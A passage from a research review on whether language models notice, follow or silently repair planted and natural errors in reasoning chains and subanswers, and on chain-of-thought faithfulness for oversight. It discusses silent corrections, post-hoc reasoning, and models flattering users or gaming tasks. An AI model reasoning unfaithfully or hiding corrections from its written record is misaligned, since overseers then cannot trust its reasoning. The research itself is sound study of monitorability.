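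Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes had less effect on their answers. Claude's overall recovery rate rose to between 74% and 77%, while its visible recoveries rose from about 3% to between 12% and 17%. Hidden recoveries became rarer in three of the four collections, so the instruction seems to have led the model to state some corrections it would otherwise have made silently.

The third experiment tested only GPT-4 and varied the evidence for the correct value. GPT-4 recovered from copying errors, where the correct number appeared earlier in the text, in 95% to 99% of cases, and from new calculation errors in 74% to 79%. When the wrong result appeared twice, it recovered in only 26% to 54% of cases. This suggests that a downstream worker is less likely to catch a wrong figure once a colleague has used it in a second step.

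Visible recoveries fell steeply along the same scale, from 58–73% for copying errors to 13–25% for repeated errors. Hidden recoveries did not follow this pattern, and in two collections they were more common after a repeated error than after a single one. This is the paper's best evidence that the two kinds of recovery differ. A model may need something to base a written correction on, such as an earlier number to copy, while an answer it reaches without using the written steps is unaffected by errors in them.

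These errors were also easy to check. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 had produced without interference, and only 7 contained a calculation error that the model then carried forward.

### Right answers from models that missed the mistake

Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, asked models to judge a solution as well as answer the question. Their MWP-MISTAKE dataset has almost 5,000 mathematics problems, each with a worked solution. Some solutions are correct. In others, a program has swapped or replaced numbers, swapped operations, inserted an unrelated step, or shuffled or deleted steps. The rest are wrong solutions that small language models produced and people checked by hand. The researchers warned the model that the solution might contain mistakes, and asked it to state whether the solution was correct, repair it if necessary and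 give the final answer.

Singh and colleagues measure error detection by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed mistakes and false alarms. GPT-4 scored only 0.61 on the program-altered solutions and their correct originals for the simplest collection of problems, but gave the right final answer 97% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.70 on the GSM8K problems and answered 96% of them correctly.

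This evidence that capable models get past errors without noticing them is weaker than it looks, because many of the alterations need not change the answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling or deleting steps introduces no explicit error, and an unrelated step does no harm if the reader skips it. In an example they print, the right answer is 5, and all six altered versions still contain the line "50 / 10 = 5", so a model could copy the answer from there. A model might also remember the answer, since GPT-4o could sometimes complete a half-finished solution almost word for word when the prompt named the dataset.

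The wrong solutions by small models are a better test, because they had all led to wrong answers. Here the pattern reversed, with GPT-4o averaging 0.94 on detection but giving the right final answer only 69% of the time. False alarms could not lower the detection score, because this group contains no correct solutions. GPT-4o did often raise false alarms on correct solutions to the hardest problems, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

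GPT-4o also did not always act on the mistakes it detected. When it was prompted only to judge the given solution and then answer based on it, its accuracy fell from 84% to 61% on GSM8K problems where that solution contained mistakes made by small models.

The dataset therefore supports the optimistic view more strongly on noticing real errors than on repairing them, and the high scores on altered solutions are weak evidence for or against it. The model's own ability seems to limit repair. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o reached the right answer in 84% of cases where it had detected a small model's mistake, but in only about a quarter of cases where it had detected its own. The second group is harder by design, since it contains only problems that GPT-4o had already failed. A worker can usually correct an upstream error if it could have done the upstream step itself, but people often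 divide a task because the downstream worker could not do that step.

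## The view that workers should take subanswers as given

Some researchers would rather the organiser multiplied by 35. Her answer will be wrong, but anyone who reviews the trip can find the mistake, because the file contains the figure of 35 seats and an answer that follows from it. They can then fix the answer by correcting the figure. If she instead used the right figure without saying so, the school would get the right answer, but the file would not support it.

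This view is about what workers should do, so evidence about whether they correct errors cannot refute it. But experiments can show what is lost when workers take wrong subanswers as given, and whether overseers get the usable record that is supposed to justify the loss.

### Why an overseer might want following

An overseer who cannot judge a model's answer may still be able to judge the steps written before it. Checking those steps is worthwhile only if the answer depends on them. It does not if the model settles on its answer before writing the steps, which Lanham and colleagues (2023) call post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hope that overseers will one day discard answers whose steps show a model flattering the user or gaming its task. This also requires that the steps produced the answer.

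Silent repair, which Yee and colleagues counted after planted errors, breaks this link even when the worker means well. It can also happen without a planted error. In one word problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o called the number left *y* and wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if *y* is zero. Two steps later it used 2 × 70 = 140 without comment, and its final answer was right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports such repairs in at most 2.1% of the correct answers from five models, and attributes them to problems the models had probably seen in training. That percentage is out of all correct answers, most of which presumably had no mistake to repair, so it doesn't measure how often a model that has made a mistake corrects it silently.

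Another argument for taking subanswers as given is that a worker who is free to repair them is also free to ignore them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that a model combining subanswers could disregard the ones that don't fit its biases. An organiser may replace 35 with 53 because she knows coaches or because she badly wants the trip to go ahead, and the file looks the same in both cases.

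None of this counts against a worker who writes "35 can't be right, so I used 53", because the overseer can check that sentence like any other. The argument is against silence, and it supports following a subanswer only over silently correcting it. The case for following subanswers even when the worker could flag an error is stronger when someone else is responsible for checking the input, or when the downstream worker knows less than the upstream one.

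### Planting a mistake to see whether the answer moves

Lanham and colleagues devised the test that most later work builds on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. In its chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%, the correct choice. The researchers then planted a mistake by having a second model rewrite one sentence so that 24% became 20%. They deleted everything after that sentence and let the first model write the rest, and it reached 6%. Then they asked it for the single most likely answer. 6% was not among the choices, and the model picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was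 slightly closer to 6%. The original question, which gave the correct figure of 24%, was still in the context.

The table gives the results for each set. The sensitivity score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the position of the mistake.

| Questions | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
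| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model followed planted mistakes most often on the questions it was least able to answer without a chain of reasoning. The amount the chain improved accuracy predicted this less well. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other question set except AQuA. All the scores may be slightly low, because the researchers judged that the second model wrote a plausible mistake only about 80% of the time or somewhat more.

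Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, doubts that such tests reveal which steps a model relies on. Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school maths problems and asked Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning. The model was mostly copying the answer from the last line. Garcia found that a model with 32 billion parameters hardly did this. Lanham's chains almost always state an answer near the end too, so the final question may have added little, and the model's real chance to recover came while it was writing the remaining steps.

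### Model size

The best-known result from Lanham and colleagues is that larger models depend less on their written reasoning. To save computing time, they tested this by counting how often each model's answers differed with and without a chain of thought, rather than by planting mistakes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems of 2 to 16 numbers, the chain mattered less for larger models and easier sums. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

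Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other families of models and found similar trends under some conditions. They also found that the measure is flawed, because a weak model that tends to pick "A" whatever the question gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and so appears to ignore its reasoning. After they corrected for such habits, small models looked less unfaithful. Differences in accuracy then accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the score, so the measure may largely reflect ability.

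A newer experiment found the opposite trend. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave open models a puzzle with four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps. The models wrote out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters gave the answer implied by the wrong arrangement 16% to 18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97% to 100% of the time. The smallest models usually gave a different answer because they lost track of the letters, not because they caught the error.

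Xin's explanation reconciles the two results. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, it doesn't need the steps, and larger models can do this more often. In the box puzzle, even the largest models did no better than chance on four or more swaps unless they wrote the steps. When models need the steps, more capable ones use them more consistently. The models ran with thinking mode off and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to current reasoning models, which may be able to track more swaps internally.

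### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked whether writing the reasoning differently would make answers depend on it more. They took 300 questions from each of four sets and had a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 answer them by ordinary chain of thought, by decomposition in one context, or by factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts.

In factored decomposition, the model first sends out the subquestions that don't depend on other answers, then inserts the subanswers into the remaining ones and sends out the next batch, until it can answer the original question. To test each method, the researchers planted mistakes much as Lanham and colleagues had, trying three different steps in each piece of reasoning.

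| Method | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy without planted mistakes | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9.6% | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 28.7% | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 33.6% | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

One question was whether spiders can help aubergine farmers control parasites. The first subanswer listed insects among the pests, and the planted subanswer was that spiders do not eat pests. The model changed its answer from yes to no.

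The last column comes from a separate test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer and says they are curious what the model thinks. The written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Decomposing the question within one context made answers three times as sensitive to planted mistakes as ordinary chain of thought did, but it also made the model easier to sway with a suggestion. So a model can follow its written steps closely and still mislead an overseer if the suggestion has already biased those steps. Answering subquestions in separate contexts helps because a model given only "Do spiders eat insects?" doesn't see the user's suggestion.

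They also lowered accuracy by about four points. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that didn't make sense on its own, got no useful reply and asked it again. The study covers one model from 2023 and says that further training might change the trade-off.

### Honest reasoning or fragile reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues see the rise from 9.6% to 33.6% as an improvement. Someone who only wants correct answers would be worried by it, because most of the original answers were right and a wrong step now spoils three and a half times as many.

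One of their own examples can be read both ways. The question was what happens if a person sees a full moon, and the right choice was "nothing in particular". The planted step was that seeing one turns people into wolves. Two steps later the model wrote that nothing special happens, and it chose the right answer. The test counts this as ignoring the reasoning. A user would be glad to get the right answer, but an overseer would be left with a record that says people turn into wolves and then concludes that nothing special happens.

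*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) cites Lanham's work and inserts a false answer into a model's reasoning, but it counts unchanged final answers as a good result and calls their share "fidelity". The paper studies ways to save memory by discarding part of what a model stores about earlier text. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the model kept 91% of its answers with its full memory, and between 7% and 36% with four methods of discarding part of it. Lanham and colleagues would take 91% as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. However, one difference between the tests favours Ai and colleagues' interpretation. Their main set-up adds a bare false claim and leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, so a model may reject the claim because it relies on that reasoning.

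A second test, correcting a wrong step, could separate the readings. Planting a mistake shows whether a bad step can spoil a good answer, but an overseer also needs to know whether correcting a bad step fixes a bad answer. A worker who ignores the steps will respond to neither change, while a vigilant worker will resist the mistake and accept the correction. Neither Lanham's group nor Radhakrishnan's planted corrections.

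We can use these figures to estimate roughly how good the overseer has to be. If each of 100 questions had one wrong step, about 10 final answers would change with plain chains of thought and about 34 with separate contexts. To bring the 34 down to 10, the overseer would have to correct 71% of the wrong subanswers before the model combined them. This estimate leaves out the four points of lost accuracy and assumes that real mistakes change answers as often as planted ones.

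In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted mistakes in reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. Jia and Mu argue that both results are bad for overseers, because on easy tasks the steps carry no information about the answer, and on hard ones the error spreads before a monitor can intervene. But the overseer can still intervene on hard tasks if the final answer waits until someone has checked the subanswers, as factored decomposition allows.

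Workers also follow the reasoning they are given most closely where they are least able to catch a mistake in it. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the same exam questions in eight languages. On questions of knowledge, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite shifted the model's confidence in 4% of its English answers and 35% of its answers in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. Mathematics and logic questions showed no such trend.

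A model that is able to object may still follow a wrong answer. In the box puzzle, if the steps before the edit are right, the line above it still shows the correct arrangement, and a model can expose the error by redoing a single swap from there, although Xin writes that it could recover only by redoing every swap from the start. The largest Qwen3 model hardly ever got a swap wrong by itself, yet it followed the wrong arrangement almost every time. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its three worked examples contained no corrections. An overseer can count on such a model to use what is written, even though it can't be relied on to catch a colleague's mistake by checking the previous line.

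### Judges who had to assume the subclaims were true

In a 2020 experiment, Ought told some participants to take subanswers as given. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was.

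The instruction makes sense because Ought passed a claim only if the judges accepted every step. A false subclaim was therefore another judge's responsibility. In the coach example, one judge would decide whether 35 seats per coach means that the pupils won't fit, and another would check whether the hire firm lists 35 seats.

Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees and 2,722 judgments. Of the trees, 24 were for true claims. At least four people judged each step. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

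| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations (depth 1) | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge (depth 2) | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These are close to the best figures the data allow, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, and separately for each depth. The perfect precision at depth 0 rests on two accepted claims. At depth 2, the chosen rule nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to put a step above 50%, precision fell to 60% and recall was 50%. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 49%. Ought does not claim that depth 2 did better than depth 1. The published counts for the two shallower depths add up to 51 trees, so the rows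 are not exactly comparable.

Requiring every step to pass is partly responsible for the low recall, because false alarms add up along a tree just as errors do. If judges accept a sound step 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 52% of the time.

The judges also tended to believe the claims they were shown. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. They didn't show this tendency when they saw only a main claim, and their median estimate was then 50% whether the claim was true or false. Some of the shift was reasonable, since experts had picked the quotations to persuade. But the judges often failed to notice that key evidence was missing. By Ought's count, this happened with eight of the nine false claims that passed under the more ordinary rule.

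One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None established that the reviewer wanted the politics to spread, and in fact the reviewer wanted to spread the film's artistic view of history. A judge could have seen this gap while assuming every subclaim to be true. The second expert had seen the whole review but could reply only with quotations, and so could not state that the argument had a gap.

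The judges could not detect some other errors from the quotations alone. One false claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, but the relevant remarks were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. To detect the error, the judge needed a document that somebody else had, as did the organiser with the plausible figure of 51 seats.

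All the judges were told to assume the subclaims were true, so the experiment cannot show whether that instruction made them less critical. It does show that people who don't have to check their inputs may still check the remaining inference badly. Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups, since he could find none.

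Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts. A swapped number may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes workers make in practice, and experiments with planted errors predict how often workers catch real ones only if the two kinds are similar. A worker's own evidence may protect it from a wrong subanswer, as knowledge of school science seems to have protected Lanham's model, but the worker may also fail to use that evidence, as in Xin's boxes. There is little reason to prefer that workers follow subanswers if they usually report the errors they notice, because overseers can then have both the right answer and an honest record. The reason remains if workers notice errors and keep quiet. Checking subanswers also takes time and produces false alarms, which could do more harm than the errors it catches, especially where someone else is already checking each step.

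## Mistakes planted in chains of thought

Experimenters who plant a mistake know where it is and what should have been there instead. To study a model's own mistakes, they first need skilled readers or a stronger model to find them. But a planted mistake is usually in a problem that the model can solve, at a step it would normally get right, so a model that corrects planted mistakes may still miss the ones it makes itself or receives from a similar model.

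### Five kinds of damage

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of a solution to a GSM8K school problem and had them finish it. Each model worked once from the original steps and once from a damaged version. The damage took five forms:

- A wrong sum replaces a right one, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- The unit changes partway through, so that 3 hours becomes 10,800 seconds where the original had 180 minutes.
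- After a correct sum, a new line says that the problem's author thinks the result is something else.
- Some steps are missing, and the text jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:".
- Irrelevant remarks appear between the correct steps.

The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Damage | Four open models, 3–8 billion parameters | Four open models, 109–685 billion | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
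|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | 29 to 58 | 3 to 8 | −1 to 7 | 25 |
| Changed unit | 6 to 33 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 8 | 20 |
| False claim credited to the author | 2 to 17 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 4 | −2 |
| Missing steps | 0 to 15 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | −3 to 6 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 4 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of 20–30% from changed units even for the largest models, but its detailed results show a loss of no more than 8 points for any of those models. Larger models did better mainly on wrong sums, where the loss was about 17 points smaller for each tenfold increase in parameters. That estimate relies on guesses, because the makers of the closed models do not publish parameter counts. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed that GPT-4o-mini has a trillion parameters, yet it lost 25 points, so age and training may matter as much as size.

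Some of the planted sums are obviously wrong, such as 40 − 7 = 89, which a model can easily reject. Yee and colleagues had already found that models recover more often from large errors than from small ones. The changed units are hardly errors. GPT-4o-mini lost a mark for answering 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes, which is the same length of time, although the question did ask for minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions do not specify a unit.

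The models received the steps as a "partial solution" in the prompt, much as a downstream worker receives a subanswer. In the printed responses, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and calculated from it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the steps and correct any mistakes, then used the right number without identifying the wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the partial solution contained a typo. The accuracy scores cannot show how common each kind of response was, but they suggest that crude errors in someone else's arithmetic seldom lead large models to a wrong answer when the prompt still includes the question.

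### A wrong sum that stays in the text

Phan and colleagues put a mistake into a reasoning model's own thinking. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution, made an arithmetic slip at the earliest plausible step and stopped there. The tested model then continued as if it had written the opening itself. The researchers checked separately whether the thinking ended in the right result and whether the final answer was right.

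One problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 continued from the mistake, calculated that 10 eggs were left and ended its thinking with $20. In its final answer it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and reached the correct $18, without mentioning that this differed from its thinking.

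The three DeepSeek-R1 models in the test, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, usually gave the right answer but left the error standing. They did so in 55%, 77% and 74% of cases on GSM8K problems, and openly corrected the error in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%, and gave a wrong answer in the other 37%. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, it openly corrected the error in 82% of cases.

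Phan and colleagues tested whether the models remembered the answers by using problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with new numbers, names and settings. Besides hiding the question, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" to test whether the models ignored their thinking. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after wrong thinking.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to the thinking |
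|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 12% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55% | 69% | 41% | 32% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 72% | 67% | 63% |

The rewritten problems rule out memory as the main explanation. The evidence that the model doesn't simply ignore the thinking is less complete. The question was hidden, but the corrupted thinking still included the number of eggs Janet eats (3) and the number she bakes with (4). The model could therefore redo the sum from those numbers, which a worker who receives only "6" could not do.

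In another variation, the researchers ended the thinking immediately after the slip. Qwen3-4B then answered 81% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 63% when it could keep thinking. Longer reasoning gave it more chances to notice the slip but also produced more text built on the wrong number. On MATH500, it answered only 8% correctly when its thinking was ended early, so stopping early seems to help only on problems the model can solve without much thought.

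### Looking for the correction inside the model

A language model represents each token internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Phan and colleagues took 1,000 GSM8K questions and compared two runs on each, one with correct thinking and one with a planted error that the thinking never corrected. Both runs ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer, and then averaged the difference between the two runs over all questions:

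*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ₚₗₐₙₜₑ𝒹 − *h*_clean).

They call *v* the "critique vector". When they translated it into each model's vocabulary, the closest tokens included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for the largest R1 model.

Adding *v* to Qwen3-4B's activations while it worked on GSM8K problems with a planted error raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting *v* lowered it to just over 50%. Adding *v* also helped models find the wrong step in solutions from two other collections, but the gains were smaller. On one of them, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's score rose from 26% to 33%. Adding the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. In a few cases, *v* led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions.

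It is less clear what the vector represents. Phan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart, then applied it to runs with a planted error and a wrong final answer. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries. A classifier that detected only successful recovery would have rejected nearly all of them, so this one was evidently responding in part to the damaged text. A second classifier, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recoveries from failures well. By that point, however, the recoveries contained correct sums and the failures contained wrong ones, so the classifier may have detected the result of a correction rather than its cause.

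If the vector does strengthen error detection, a developer could use it to make a downstream model more critical of its input. Phan and colleagues derived the vector from errors in the model's own thinking, but it improved detection on datasets that supply solutions in the prompt.

### Errors the models made themselves

Phan and colleagues also ran the four models without planting mistakes. The thinking and the final answer nearly always agreed, whether right or wrong. The paper gives a recovery rate of 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, but this is a share of all questions, and most of them had no error to recover from. The thinking ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of all questions, made up of 15.6% where the final answer was also wrong and 1.9% where it was right. The model therefore recovered in 1.9/17.5, or about 11%, of the cases where it could have.

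The next table shows the same calculation for each model. The figures for planted errors are minimums because the R1 models' share of open corrections is known only to be under 6%.

| Model | Right answer after wrong thinking, planted error | Right answer after wrong thinking, own error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | at least 35% | 5% |
| R1, 8 billion | at least 55% | 11% |
| R1, 14 billion | at least 77% | 7% |
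| R1, 32 billion | at least 74% | 9% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. A model makes its own errors on problems it finds hard, while the planted errors were spread across all the problems, including the 84% that the 8-billion-parameter model could solve unaided. When a model reaches a wrong result without a planted error, any checks it made have also failed to correct the mistake. The comparison therefore can't show how much harder a natural error is to correct on an equally difficult problem, but it does show that a model's recovery rate from planted errors poorly predicts how often it will recover from its own.

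Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied how natural errors develop. They collected solutions to competition problems from the smallest R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro marked the invalid passages, and people checked its work. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the solution. The reasoning after an error was usually coherent and consistent with it, and wrong solutions were much longer than right ones.

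The researchers then deleted everything from the first error onwards and had the model try again several times from the last valid passage. In just over 20% of the failures, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. In the rest, removing the error was not enough, and a model or person of similar ability who took over the work would face the same limit.

### Training on artificial mistakes

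The most direct comparison of planted and natural errors comes from a failed attempt to teach self-correction. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. Four fifths of the worked solutions in the training data were correct throughout. In the rest, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training rewarded the models only for recognising and correcting the wrong steps, not for producing them.

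The researchers trained a second version of each model on correct solutions alone and collected its mistakes. They then showed the first version solutions that stopped after an error, which was either artificial or one the second version had made. On multiplication, the model based on Google's Gemma recognised 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the second version's. Qwen recognised 100% of the artificial errors and corrected 99%, but it recognised 78% of the second version's errors and corrected 40%. On sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the artificial errors and 8% of the second version's.

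Wu and colleagues checked whether the artificial errors in multiplication matched the models' own. They took 100 natural errors from each model and had their program generate 10,000 errors at the same point. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors were among those generated, identical to the last digit. So the models had been trained on the kinds of error they make, and still missed most of them or failed to correct them.

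Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that natural errors depend on context. The program failed to carry a digit at random places, most of which the model could handle. The model's own errors occur at steps where it tends to make them, and it still has that tendency when it redoes the step. Qwen repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. These are very small models. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning works better because it trains a model on its own attempts.

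Each model received errors made by another model built on the same base and trained on the same task, rather than its own. Developers who split a task into steps often send every step to copies of one model, and the later copy is then likely to be weakest where the earlier copy went wrong. A different model, or a person, would at least have different weaknesses.

### A weaker model's thoughts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did use the errors of a different worker. They put four kinds of unhelpful text into the thinking of reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

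- Uninformative thoughts ramble without using anything from the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts solve another problem entirely.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the problem, for example finding *p*(6) when the question asks for *p*(8).
- Incorrect thoughts address the right problem and reach a wrong answer. They were genuine failures by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, which the researchers chose because it makes many mistakes.

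In the first test, the models only had to say whether a thought was helpful. They did this well for the first three kinds of thought, and larger models did better. They were poor at spotting incorrect thoughts, and much worse at it than at solving the same problems from scratch.

In the second test, the researchers inserted the thought into the model's own thinking, and the model had to continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, including the irrelevant ones that the models had easily identified. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with incorrect thoughts, but accuracy stayed well below its level without the inserted thought. In three families of models, larger models did worse than smaller ones when the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, because the larger models were more likely to continue it.

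A worker that is asked to judge a subanswer is doing the first task, and one that comes across the subanswer in its own reasoning is doing the second. The results support asking for a separate judgment when the likely fault is a misunderstood question. This looks less promising when the subanswer addresses the right question but gets it wrong, because the models handled such errors badly in both tests. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

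### The same error from the model and from the user

Most planted errors appear in text that the model treats as its own, while a downstream worker receives errors in a message from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the difference this makes. In one condition, the question "What is 1 + 1?" is followed by "The answer is 3" in the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words are part of the user's message. The self-correction blind spot is

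1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in 20 of 100 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and three sets of problems, ranging from trivial questions to long solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%.

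The models usually had the knowledge to correct the error, since they did so when it came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors presented as its own, and from 79% when "Wait" was added. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, however, so these scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

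Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical reply in common collections of training examples contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers. Replies written by reasoning models contain dozens of these words. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such replies, nearly all unrelated to mathematics, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a 70-billion-parameter R1 model recovered slightly more often from errors planted in its own output than from errors in the user's message.

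The comparison changes the error's position as well as its apparent author. An error in the user's message comes before a fresh reply, whereas an error in the model's reply comes at a point where the model could reasonably stop writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two effects, so some of the blind spot may come from the error's position. A worker who gets a colleague's subanswer in a new message would benefit whether the cause is position or apparent authorship.

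That benefit shrinks when the errors are real. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui suggests that passing a model's output to another agent could get around the blind spot, but judging by these figures, a copy of the same model would catch few of these mistakes.

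### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a different explanation. They write the model's internal state at step *t* as *h*ₜ and use the matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ to describe how a small disturbance at one step affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over all the steps gives the effect of an early disturbance on the final state. Let ρ be the size of the product's largest eigenvalue. Applying the product repeatedly makes disturbances fade if ρ is below 1 and makes some of them grow if ρ is above 1. They argue that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own errors then grow until it can no longer recognise them.

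They also derive how strongly a word like "Wait" must disturb the state to trigger a correction. Its strength κ, which lies between 0 and 1, must exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But for a model with ρ = 1.31, a value they measured, the threshold is −0.13, so any word would exceed it. The formula constrains κ only when ρ is below 1, where their theory predicts no blind spot. They concede that the threshold is vacuous for larger ρ, yet they explain the success of "Wait" with an example in which ρ is 0.95.

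A more basic problem is that the theory treats an external error as fixed text and an internal one as a disturbance of the model's state. In Tsui's experiments, both errors were fixed text that the experimenter had inserted, so this difference cannot explain the results. Petrova and Vejsiu report higher values of ρ in models with a large blind spot, but training data could explain both. For a worker given someone else's error, the theory predicts nothing beyond what Tsui's simpler explanation already does.

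### What the label changes

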